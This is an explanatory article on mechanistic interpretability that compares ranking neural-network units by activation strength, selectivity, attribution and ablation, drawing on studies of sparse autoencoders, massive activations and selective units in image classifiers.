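# Why high activation magnitude is a weak guide to a unit's causal importance

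## What it means for a unit to be active and for a unit to matter

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A language model, which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, produces a new list at every layer for every token. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers do. Researchers often start by ranking thousands or millions of internal variables to find the few responsible for some concept or behaviour.

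Activation size is an obvious way to rank variables, but it doesn't measure their effect on the model's output. If a variable is zero on most text and jumps to 40 whenever the text mentions a bridge, it clearly has something to do with bridges, but the model's answer about bridges may not depend on it. To show that it does, a researcher has to change the variable and measure what happens to the output, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) insist in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*.

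### Neurons, feature maps and latents

A unit is any single internal variable that a researcher can rank. In image classifiers, the usual unit is a convolutional feature map. The network slides one small filter across the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. Researchers then summarize the resulting grid by its maximum or average.

In language models, the traditional unit is the neuron. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The network multiplies the incoming activations by one vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function to get a single number, the neuron's activation. It then multiplies the other vector by that number and adds the product to the residual stream, the running total that later layers take as input.

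Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

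A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Write x for the list of activations at some point in the model. The SAE's encoder computes one number for each entry i in a large dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of learned vectors:

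x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each dictionary entry is a latent (many papers say "feature"), with activation fᵢ(x) and decoder direction dᵢ. Training pushes x̂ to match x closely while keeping most latents at zero on any one input, either by penalizing large activations or by capping how many latents can be active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

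### Why the raw number depends on the scale

A latent adds fᵢ(x)dᵢ to the reconstruction, which is its activation times a vector. The activation has no fixed meaning without the vector. If we double wᵢ and bᵢ and halve dᵢ, the latent's activation doubles on every input, but the product and the language model's behavior stay the same.

So researchers have to pick a convention. Bricken and colleagues give every decoder direction a length of one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary during training, but multiply each latent's activation by its decoder length before reporting it. They also include the length in the penalty term, because otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty by using tiny activations and very long decoder vectors, without improving the reconstruction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes rescaling the decoder to unit length after training and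 adjusting the encoder so that the SAE's output stays the same. Activations from dictionaries with different conventions are on different scales, so using them to rank latents across those dictionaries can be misleading.

Unit-length directions help, but they don't make activations comparable everywhere, because layers differ in the typical size of their activations and labs differ in how they rescale those activations before training an SAE on them. Delisle and Tan (2026) also point out in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a latent whose direction only partly lines up with a signal needs a larger activation to contribute as much to it as a fully aligned latent would. At an angle of 60 degrees, it needs twice the activation. When Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, the dictionaries split one dominant signal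 among different sets of latents. The size of a latent's activation can therefore depend partly on how a particular training run divided the signal.

### What a causal claim has to specify

A unit's causal effect is the model's output with the unit altered minus its output with the unit left alone. It is defined for a specific output, intervention, set of inputs and set of token positions.

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average over some dataset, and the choice can affect the result. Zeroing an SAE latent subtracts fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the residual stream (Liu and Deng, 2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*). Activation patching replaces the activation with the value it took on another input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at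 ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to the unit's activation, or how fast the output would change if the activation changed a little. Multiplying the gradient by a proposed change in activation gives an attribution, which estimates the effect of that intervention to first order without performing it.

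Whether a unit matters depends on every item in the definition. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's importance as a random variable because it changes with the input and with what the researcher substitutes for the component's activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original prompt identifies the parts that track the language. A unit could therefore matter a great deal in one experiment and not at all in the other.

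A unit's importance also depends on the input, so a claim that it matters is true or false only relative to a particular question. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how strongly the model favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". A latent for California was among the five with the largest ablation effects. They then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The California latent had little effect on this answer, as one would hope, since the rivalry has nothing to do with the state.

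How much a unit seems to matter also depends on how the model's output is measured. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, works out that "Mary" should follow "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that make the model less likely to give the right answer. The same patching procedure flagged both heads when the effect was measured by the logit difference between the two names, but only one when it was measured by the probability of the right name. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) raises the further problem that a measure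 can be stuck at its limit. If a model gets every test question right with or without a unit, accuracy will show no effect even if removing the unit shrinks the model's margin over wrong answers.

The measured effect of ablating a latent depends on which tokens the ablation covers. Templeton and colleagues zeroed a latent at one specific token at a time. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, zeroed it at every token except the first. If a latent fires early in a prompt but is inactive at the final token, ablating it only at the final token has no effect, but ablating it across the whole prompt may have a large one.

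SAE reconstructions are imperfect, so replacing x with x̂ changes the model's output even before any latent is ablated. Hoang and colleagues therefore compare the reconstruction without the latent to the full reconstruction, rather than to the original activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another solution, which is to compute the reconstruction error on the original input, add it back and hold it fixed during the ablation. In both cases the measured change comes from the latent, though the surrounding model differs slightly between the two set-ups.

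A claim like "this latent matters for deception" is incomplete unless it specifies the output, the intervention, the inputs and the positions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave such choices implicit, although the results depend on them.

### Four rankings and one small network

Researchers rank units in four main ways:

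- by activation strength, the maximum or average size of a unit's activation on some set of inputs;
- by frequency or selectivity, meaning how often a unit fires, or how differently it activates on examples with and without a concept (a contrast score);
- by attribution;
- by intervening on each unit and measuring the causal effect.

Measuring a unit's activation strength, frequency or selectivity requires only a record of activations. Attribution also requires gradients, and intervention requires extra runs of the model for every unit tested, so it is tempting to rank units by their activations alone when the dictionary has 34 million entries. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives magnitude analysis, gradient detection and causal attribution separate headings but groups them all as "localizing methods", so a newcomer might treat them as interchangeable.

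A network small enough to work out by hand shows that they aren't. Let four units have activations a₁ to a₄, and let the output be

0.02a₁ + 2a₂ − 1a₃ + 0a₄

On some input the activations are 40, 1.5, 2 and 10, so the output is 1.8. The intervention sets one unit to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

| Unit | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Output after zeroing | Rank by activation | Rank by absolute effect |
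|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1st | 3rd |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | −1.2 | 4th | 1st |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3.8 | 3rd | 2nd |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 2nd | 4th |

The units rank 1, 4, 3, 2 by activation strength and 2, 3, 1, 4 by absolute effect. Unit 2 has the largest effect on the output but the weakest activation, while unit 4 has the second-strongest activation and no effect. Unit 3 lowers the output, which activation sizes alone cannot show. The weights were chosen to make the two rankings disagree, so the example is not evidence of how often they disagree in a real model.

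The example also shows that rescaling can change a unit's activation without changing its effect. If we divide unit 1's activation by 100 and multiply its weight by 100, its activation becomes 0.4, its weight becomes 2, and its contribution is still 0.8. The network computes exactly what it did before and the ranking by effect is the same, but unit 1 drops from first to last in the activation ranking.

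In this network, the effect of zeroing a unit is, apart from the sign, its activation times its weight. The weight is the unit's downstream sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the activation increases by one. Activation strength measures only the activation. Real networks are not linear, so a unit's sensitivity depends on the rest of the input and on the size of the intervention. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latents in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and the resulting changes in the logits seldom lay along a single direction.

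Guo and colleagues report a case from a real model in which the more active of two latents had the smaller effect on the output. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the larger model Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A feature-importance method that uses recorded activations and outputs picked out 39 latents for the task. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that latent, like unit 3 in the toy network, had been lowering the probability of the answer. The first edit was four times as large as the second. Decoder directions in this set-up have unit length, so the size of an edit equals the latent's activation pooled over the tokens, and the difference in outcome must come from sensitivity. Guo and colleagues say they chose this example after the fact, so it shows only that such cases exist.

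In a broader comparison, Liu and Deng picked latents whose decoder directions point towards a coherent group of output tokens. They paired each with a latent that has no such alignment, has a decoder direction of nearly the same length and fires at the same position in the same prompt. Zeroing the aligned latents changed the logit of their top associated token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Zeroing their partners changed the same logit by a median of about 0.02 to 0.13. Some of this gap may come from larger activation rather than greater sensitivity, because Liu and Deng matched the pairs on decoder length but not on activation, and they tested each aligned latent on the prompt where it fires most strongly. Measuring the effect on the aligned latent's top token also favours the aligned latents, but the gap was even wider on a measure that covers the entire vocabulary.

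Activation strength still has some use. Zeroing a unit that is already at zero changes nothing, so researchers can at least use recorded activations to rule out silent units for that kind of test. If sensitivities differed little from unit to unit, or if strongly active units also tended to have high sensitivities, ranking units by activation would give nearly the same order as ranking them by effect. Researchers have to measure whether trained networks meet either condition.

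## The case for ranking units by activation strength

Ranking units by activation strength takes one pass of a text through the model and doesn't require choosing an output, a measure or an intervention beforehand. This helps early on, because ablation requires a specific question, such as whether the model answers "Sacramento" or "Albany", and someone starting to examine a new dictionary of latents usually doesn't have one yet.

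### Finding and naming latents

Templeton and colleagues had too many latents to inspect one by one, so they searched mainly by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at the latents that fired most strongly on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest latent was the one for the bridge itself. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. This list describes well what the phrase is about. The Golden Gate latent also had the highest average activation on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they show.

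To name a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each latent with examples from its top 20 texts. If the examples are full of "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the latent presumably responds to typos. Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so researchers now give them to a language model and ask it for the common pattern. *DECODE* (2026) describes this process and tries to debug it.

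There are good reasons to look at a latent's strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations fitted the labels well, and the weak ones less well. They also observed that rounding small activations to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They added that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behavior, though they didn't measure this directly.

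Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, removed weak activations to make models run faster. They zeroed the values smallest in magnitude entering each weight matrix, with a separate threshold for each matrix. In Llama-3-8B, removing 25% of the values raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 5.87 to 5.94. Perplexity rose to 6.21 with 40% removed, 6.67 with 50%, and 9.06 with 65%. Liu and colleagues point out that a small activation could still have a large effect if the weights that multiply it are large. Evidently this doesn't happen often enough to raise perplexity much when 40% of the values are removed.

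### Ruling units out and ruling them in

Zeroing a silent unit changes nothing, so a record of activations can rule out most of a dictionary at once. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, a single pass eliminates more than 99.999% of the candidates at an average token. More candidates remain over a long prompt, because different latents fire on different tokens, but they are still a tiny part of the dictionary.

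This guarantee holds only for zero ablation. Mean ablation and activation patching can both raise an inactive latent above zero, and steering can do so deliberately. Templeton and colleagues took a latent for transit infrastructure that was inactive in the context and held it at five times its maximum activation. Claude then mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

The guarantee also applies only when an activation is exactly zero. This happens in SAE latents and in the neurons of older language models that use ReLU, where about 95% of activations inside the feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) are zero. Newer models mostly use smoother functions, as Liu and colleagues note, and their neurons' activations are rarely exactly zero. A neuron with a small activation probably still has a small effect, but this is no longer guaranteed.

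A concept can also be present in the model's activations when the latent labeled with it is inactive. *DECODE* describes a defect called feature absorption, in which a latent seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where a different latent fires instead.

It is much harder to show that a unit matters than to rule it out, but activation strength does carry some information about importance. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took reading-comprehension questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly and ranked the active latents in one layer by their average activation over the input. They then zeroed either the strongest or the weakest latents, in each case half as many as were active on the last token. Zeroing the weakest left 98.4% of the answers exactly right, compared with 53.4% for the strongest.

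Activation strength is a much weaker guide to which of the strong latents matter. Zeroing the ten strongest left 91.8% of answers intact. Zeroing ten latents chosen by gradient times activation left only 51.2% intact, about as much damage as zeroing the top half of the activation ranking. Shu and colleagues kept only latents with a positive estimated effect on the answer. This helps the gradient method, because activations alone can't separate latents that support the answer from those that oppose it.

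### Equally strong latents with unequal effects

One defence of activation strength is that the latents with large effects may be the ones that fire strongly. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using latents that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". For these latents, the natural output to check is the model's logit for the same word.

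Cho and colleagues zeroed each single-token latent wherever it fired in a sample of web text and recorded the average change in the logit. As controls, they used random latents from the same SAE whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the single-token latent's. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, zeroing the single-token latents did significantly more damage than zeroing the controls in 178 of 208 layers.

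A closer comparison on Gemma-2-2B used 2,626 matched pairs of latents from one family of SAEs and 4,574 from another. Cho and colleagues report the difference as a rank-biserial correlation, which is 1 if the single-token latent does more damage in every pair and 0 if neither type of latent tends to do more.

| Pairs compared | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.56–0.70 |
| Weakest quarter by activation | 0.27–0.43 |
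| Strongest quarter by activation | 0.69–0.83 |

The single-token latents' advantage over the controls grows with activation strength. The controls barely moved the logit (their median change was 0.00006), so the advantage probably grows because the single-token latents affect the logit more when they fire more strongly. Among latents with a known function, then, the stronger ones seem to matter more. But the single-token latents had larger effects than their matched controls even in the weakest quarter, so strength can't be the only difference between a latent that matters for a word and one that doesn't. The other factor is downstream sensitivity, as in the four-unit network.

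The effects are small. The median single-token latent lowered its word's logit by only 0.0024 in one SAE family and 0.0050 in the other. Later layers raise the average; in the first family, the mean fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the model's layers and 0.262 in the last. The outcome measure also favors the single-token latents, since a control might have a large effect on some other word that nobody checked.

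The matching also has a weakness. Cho and colleagues measured both latents in a pair at the positions where the single-token latent fires, but they matched the controls on their average activation over the positions where the controls themselves fire. A control could therefore be inactive at the positions tested, in which case zeroing it would have no effect and the two latents would not be equally strong there. This may explain some of the gap. Liu and Deng found a similar gap in pairs that fired at the same position, though they didn't match on activation. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, strength is less likely to explain both results.

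### Strong responses to the wrong things

Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest latents on a prompt often responded to syntax, punctuation, specific words or other details unrelated to the concept they were studying. On a prompt about deception, for example, the strongest latents might respond to commas, a question mark or the word "the". In their prompt about Kobe Bryant, a latent for the Lakers that mattered for the answer was only the 70th most active.

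To fix this, they used several prompts about the concept and kept only the latents that fired on all of them. They often also discarded latents that fired on prompts without the concept. The filter was especially important for images, because some latents fired strongly on almost any picture. Once Templeton and colleagues removed latents that also fired on a photo of Taylor Swift, the top latent for a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge was the one for the bridge. The filter works well, but it ranks latents by how their activity differs between examples rather than by strength.

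Differences of scale can also distort the ranking. Dividing each activation by the latent's own maximum partly fixes this, so that an activation of 9 with a maximum of 10 outranks one of 40 with a maximum of 100. But this raises the rank of latents that never fire strongly and contribute little to the reconstruction, and it still doesn't account for sensitivity.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to Templeton and colleagues' work, criticizes the practice of naming latents after their top examples. It notes that Claude 3 Opus rated the median text on which the Golden Gate latent fires as irrelevant to the bridge. The label fits only at very high activations, which the post roughly estimates from a graph to be less than 10% of the total. The label may be good enough for steering, where the researcher sets the latent far above its usual range, but shutting a model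 down whenever a "code error" latent fires could produce mostly false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

A commenter under the post agrees that researchers shouldn't interpret latents by their maximum activations, but defends magnitude as a guide to effect, arguing that removing the smaller activations hurts the model's predictions less than removing the larger ones. The commenter gives no figures, though the claim fits what Liu and colleagues and Shu and colleagues measured. The commenter also concedes that the small activations matter. If they feed into other computations, a latent can have one meaning at high activations and a different use at lower ones, and its top 20 examples will show only the first.

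### Massive activations

The largest activations in many language models have almost nothing to do with the text's meaning. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 values at one layer, of which at most four were massive. The massive values always appeared in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

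Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed these four values at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%, which is no better than guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. This result seems to support ranking units by activation strength, since the largest values were indispensable.

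But setting the four values to their averages over other texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model's performance depends on these values being large, but not on their responding to the input. They work as biases, constants that the network adds whatever the text. The largest one did vary between texts, with a standard deviation of 141 around a mean of 2,557. That variation is hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, yet removing it did not measurably hurt performance.

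Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain where the values come from. One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones, write them into the residual stream, later layers carry them along, and blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that they appear abruptly in a single layer. For each affected dimension k, the block that creates them computes approximately

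output in dimension k ≈ λₖ(s · h)²

Here h is the block's input for one token, s is a particular direction, and λₖ is a constant that is very large for these few dimensions. If h's component along s grows tenfold, the output grows a hundredfold. These dimensions share nearly the same s, so they spike together in almost fixed proportions.

The first token lines up with s because of its position. In an attention layer, each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. The first token has none before it, so the layer applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns its activations towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them produced massive activations. The same tokens seldom did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can act like the first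 token because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

Massive activations usually come with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. In each attention head, every token must distribute a fixed total of attention over itself and earlier tokens, even when no earlier token is relevant. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's activations to a standard size. If a few values are in the thousands, this shrinks all the others to almost nothing, so different first tokens end up as nearly the same vector. Heads can then learn to direct unneeded attention to that vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the information the first token passes to later tokens is small in magnitude, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found that sink tokens contribute nearly the same thing to every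 token that attends to them. Zeroing the massive activations removes this default target for attention in all later layers at once, which would explain why the model collapses.

Within a single forward pass, massive activations appear before the attention sink or together with it. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that they appear two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. During training, sinks may instead cause massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that gradients from the many later tokens that attend to a sink all flow back to it, and that the model learns massive activations to absorb the resulting gradient pressure.

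Models can do without massive activations if they have another way to get the same result. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with explicit bias terms in its attention layers, and it performed as well as the standard version without developing massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several models with about 7 billion parameters and changed how the models rescale activations. One change cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 153. Attention sinks became more common, and perplexity fell from 10.1 to 10.0. Switching off weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275, and perplexity got slightly worse.

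A unit can be vital to the model as a whole but irrelevant to any particular concept. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the unit's value at all, and massive activations rank highest on that test. A unit's role in a concept depends on how its value changes when the concept is present, and massive activations show almost no useful change. Patching a massive activation from a prompt about the Louvre into one about the Colosseum would replace one number near 2,557 with another.

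SAEs have the same problem because they are trained to reconstruct all activations, including the massive ones. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1-8B the latents that represent massive activations fire almost exclusively at the start-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text, and that in several models such latents make even ablation rankings unstable. Excluding the first position is easy but doesn't always work. It cut the share of activation variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

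## The case for ranking units by frequency and selectivity

Massive activations rank first by strength because they are very large in every text. A researcher can filter them out by measuring how often a unit fires and whether it fires more when a concept is present than when it is absent. The same recorded activations are enough for both measurements, though the second also requires labeled examples.

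### Four measures and their blind spots

Take a unit with activation a on each of N examples. Its frequency is the share of examples on which it is active:

frequency = (number of examples with a > 0) / N

The other three measures are contrast scores. The simplest compares the unit's mean activation on examples with the concept, μ₁, to its mean on examples without it, μ₀:

difference of means = μ₁ − μ₀

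When the examples fall into several classes, such as the ten digits, researchers often use the class selectivity index, a measure inspired by neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, define it as

selectivity = (T − R) / (T + R)

where T is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and R is its mean over all the other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same mean for every class) to 1 (active for one class only).

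The fourth measure is the correlation between the activation and a label that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. If a share p of the examples has the concept and the unit's activation has standard deviation σ over all of them, the usual formula simplifies to

correlation = (μ₁ − μ₀) √(p(1 − p)) / σ

This is the difference of means relative to how much the unit varies overall.

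Here are three invented units, scored on 100 examples with a concept and 100 without it. Unit A fires on everything, alternating between 6 and 12 when the concept is present and between 5 and 11 when it is absent. Unit B fires at 2 on 60 of the examples with the concept and on no other example. Unit C fires once, at 50, on an example that happens to contain the concept.

| Unit | Largest activation | Frequency | Mean with concept | Mean without | Difference of means | Selectivity | Correlation |
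|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 100% | 9 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| B | 2 | 30% | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| C | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Unit A fires more often than unit B but scores lower on all three contrast measures. Ranking by the largest activation puts the accidental unit C first and unit B last, although B is the unit that tracks the concept. Contrast scores lower the rank of units like A that fire on everything, and frequency lowers the rank of units like C. The selectivity index alone would not filter out C, because a unit that fires only once is perfectly selective. So it helps to combine the measures, as Templeton and colleagues did informally when they filtered latents with several prompts.

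Three of the measures also avoid the problem of scale. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a constant leaves its frequency, selectivity and correlation unchanged but changes its difference of means. For example, doubling unit A's activations would raise its difference of means to 2 and put it ahead of unit B.

The selectivity index undervalues units that respond to several classes, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit fires at strength 1 on five of them and never on the rest. Its index is 5/13, or about 0.38, although knowing whether it fired rules out half the classes. A unit that fires on a single class has an index of 1, but it is silent nine times out of ten, and its silence rules out only one class. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, is 1 bit for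 the first unit and about 0.47 bits for the second.

### The dispute over selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend on their selective units. They used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They computed each unit's selectivity on the test images, averaging each feature map over its positions. Then they zeroed one unit at a time and measured the change in test loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the right classes.

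A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from zeroing it was 0.095 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, zeroing highly selective feature maps did no more harm than zeroing unselective ones. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

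Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, partly because batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations, made feature maps less selective and networks more robust to ablation. But batch normalization also changes much else about a network, so this is only weak evidence about selectivity. They also warned that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, and that the results might differ for simpler features.

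Test loss averages over all classes, so it can hide a unit that matters for only a few. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore removed single units and measured the effect on each class separately. They used networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. Removing a unit that responds to beds from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%.

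Zhou and colleagues had only 200 test images per class, so the largest accuracy drop among the 365 classes would be partly due to chance. But the largest drop was smaller when they removed random mixtures of units instead of single units, so noise doesn't explain the whole effect.

Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had also found, but lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the correlation for the worst-hit class at about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. (The minus sign apparently comes from counting a drop in accuracy as a negative number.) Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

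Selectivity is better at predicting which class a unit matters for. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the selectivity scores of units from three copies of AlexNet. They used it to guess which class's accuracy would fall most when each unit in two other copies was removed. The classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

Another objection to the original experiment is that removing one unit may do nothing if other units carry the same information. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked the neurons of small fully connected networks by mutual information and by a version of class selectivity, then zeroed more and more neurons from the top or bottom of each ranking. Mutual information looked useless or even misleading when they ranked the whole network at once, because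 zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons did more damage than zeroing random ones. But zeroing the highest-ranked neurons generally did the most damage when they ranked each layer separately, so both scores looked useful within a layer.

These results are compatible because layers differ. First-layer neurons detect general patterns, so each one carries little information about the class, but every later layer depends on them. Second-layer neurons carry a lot of information about the class, but many of them duplicate each other. Ranking the whole network by this information therefore puts the indispensable first layer at the bottom. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

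Pooling can't fully explain what Morcos and colleagues found, however, because they also saw no positive relationship when they looked at layers separately. Batch normalization may account for some of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found that their scores predicted damage only weakly in networks that had it.

Amjad and colleagues also describe two cases in which scoring neurons one by one must fail. In the first, two neurons always have the same activation and both reveal the class, so both score highly, but the network needs only one of them. In the second, the class is "yes" exactly when one of two neurons is on and the other is off. If each neuron is on half the time, independently of the other, neither alone reveals anything about the class, so both score zero, even though together they determine it.

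### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on it. It can't tell us whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a ResNet18 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, changing α from 0 to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as at α = 0. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with only a 2% loss in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy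 even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was only about 25%.

The penalty might just shift selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations with the highest selectivity, and found that these became less selective too.

This is good evidence that image classifiers can work well without very selective units. It doesn't show whether selectivity is a good way to rank the units of an ordinary network, which may depend on its selective units even though a network trained without them can learn another solution.

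*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that how well selectivity identifies important units depends on the layer and the stage of training. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (pass through the training data), then fell over the next few epochs everywhere except in the last of the network's four main modules. Penalizing selectivity from the start made the final network worse, but penalizing it from the fifth epoch made little difference. In the earlier modules, zeroing the most selective units did less damage than zeroing random ones, although the gap was smaller early in training. In the last module, zeroing the most selective units did more damage than zeroing random ones throughout training.

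### Selective units in language models

The class-specific damage that Zhou and colleagues found has a close parallel in language models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses the GPT-2 task from earlier, in which the model must identify Mary as the person John gave the book to. Some SAE latents fire mostly when one particular name is the right answer. Zeroing the ten most selective latents one at a time lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the latent's name was right, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Zeroing the top five together lowered the average over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.47, and the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time.

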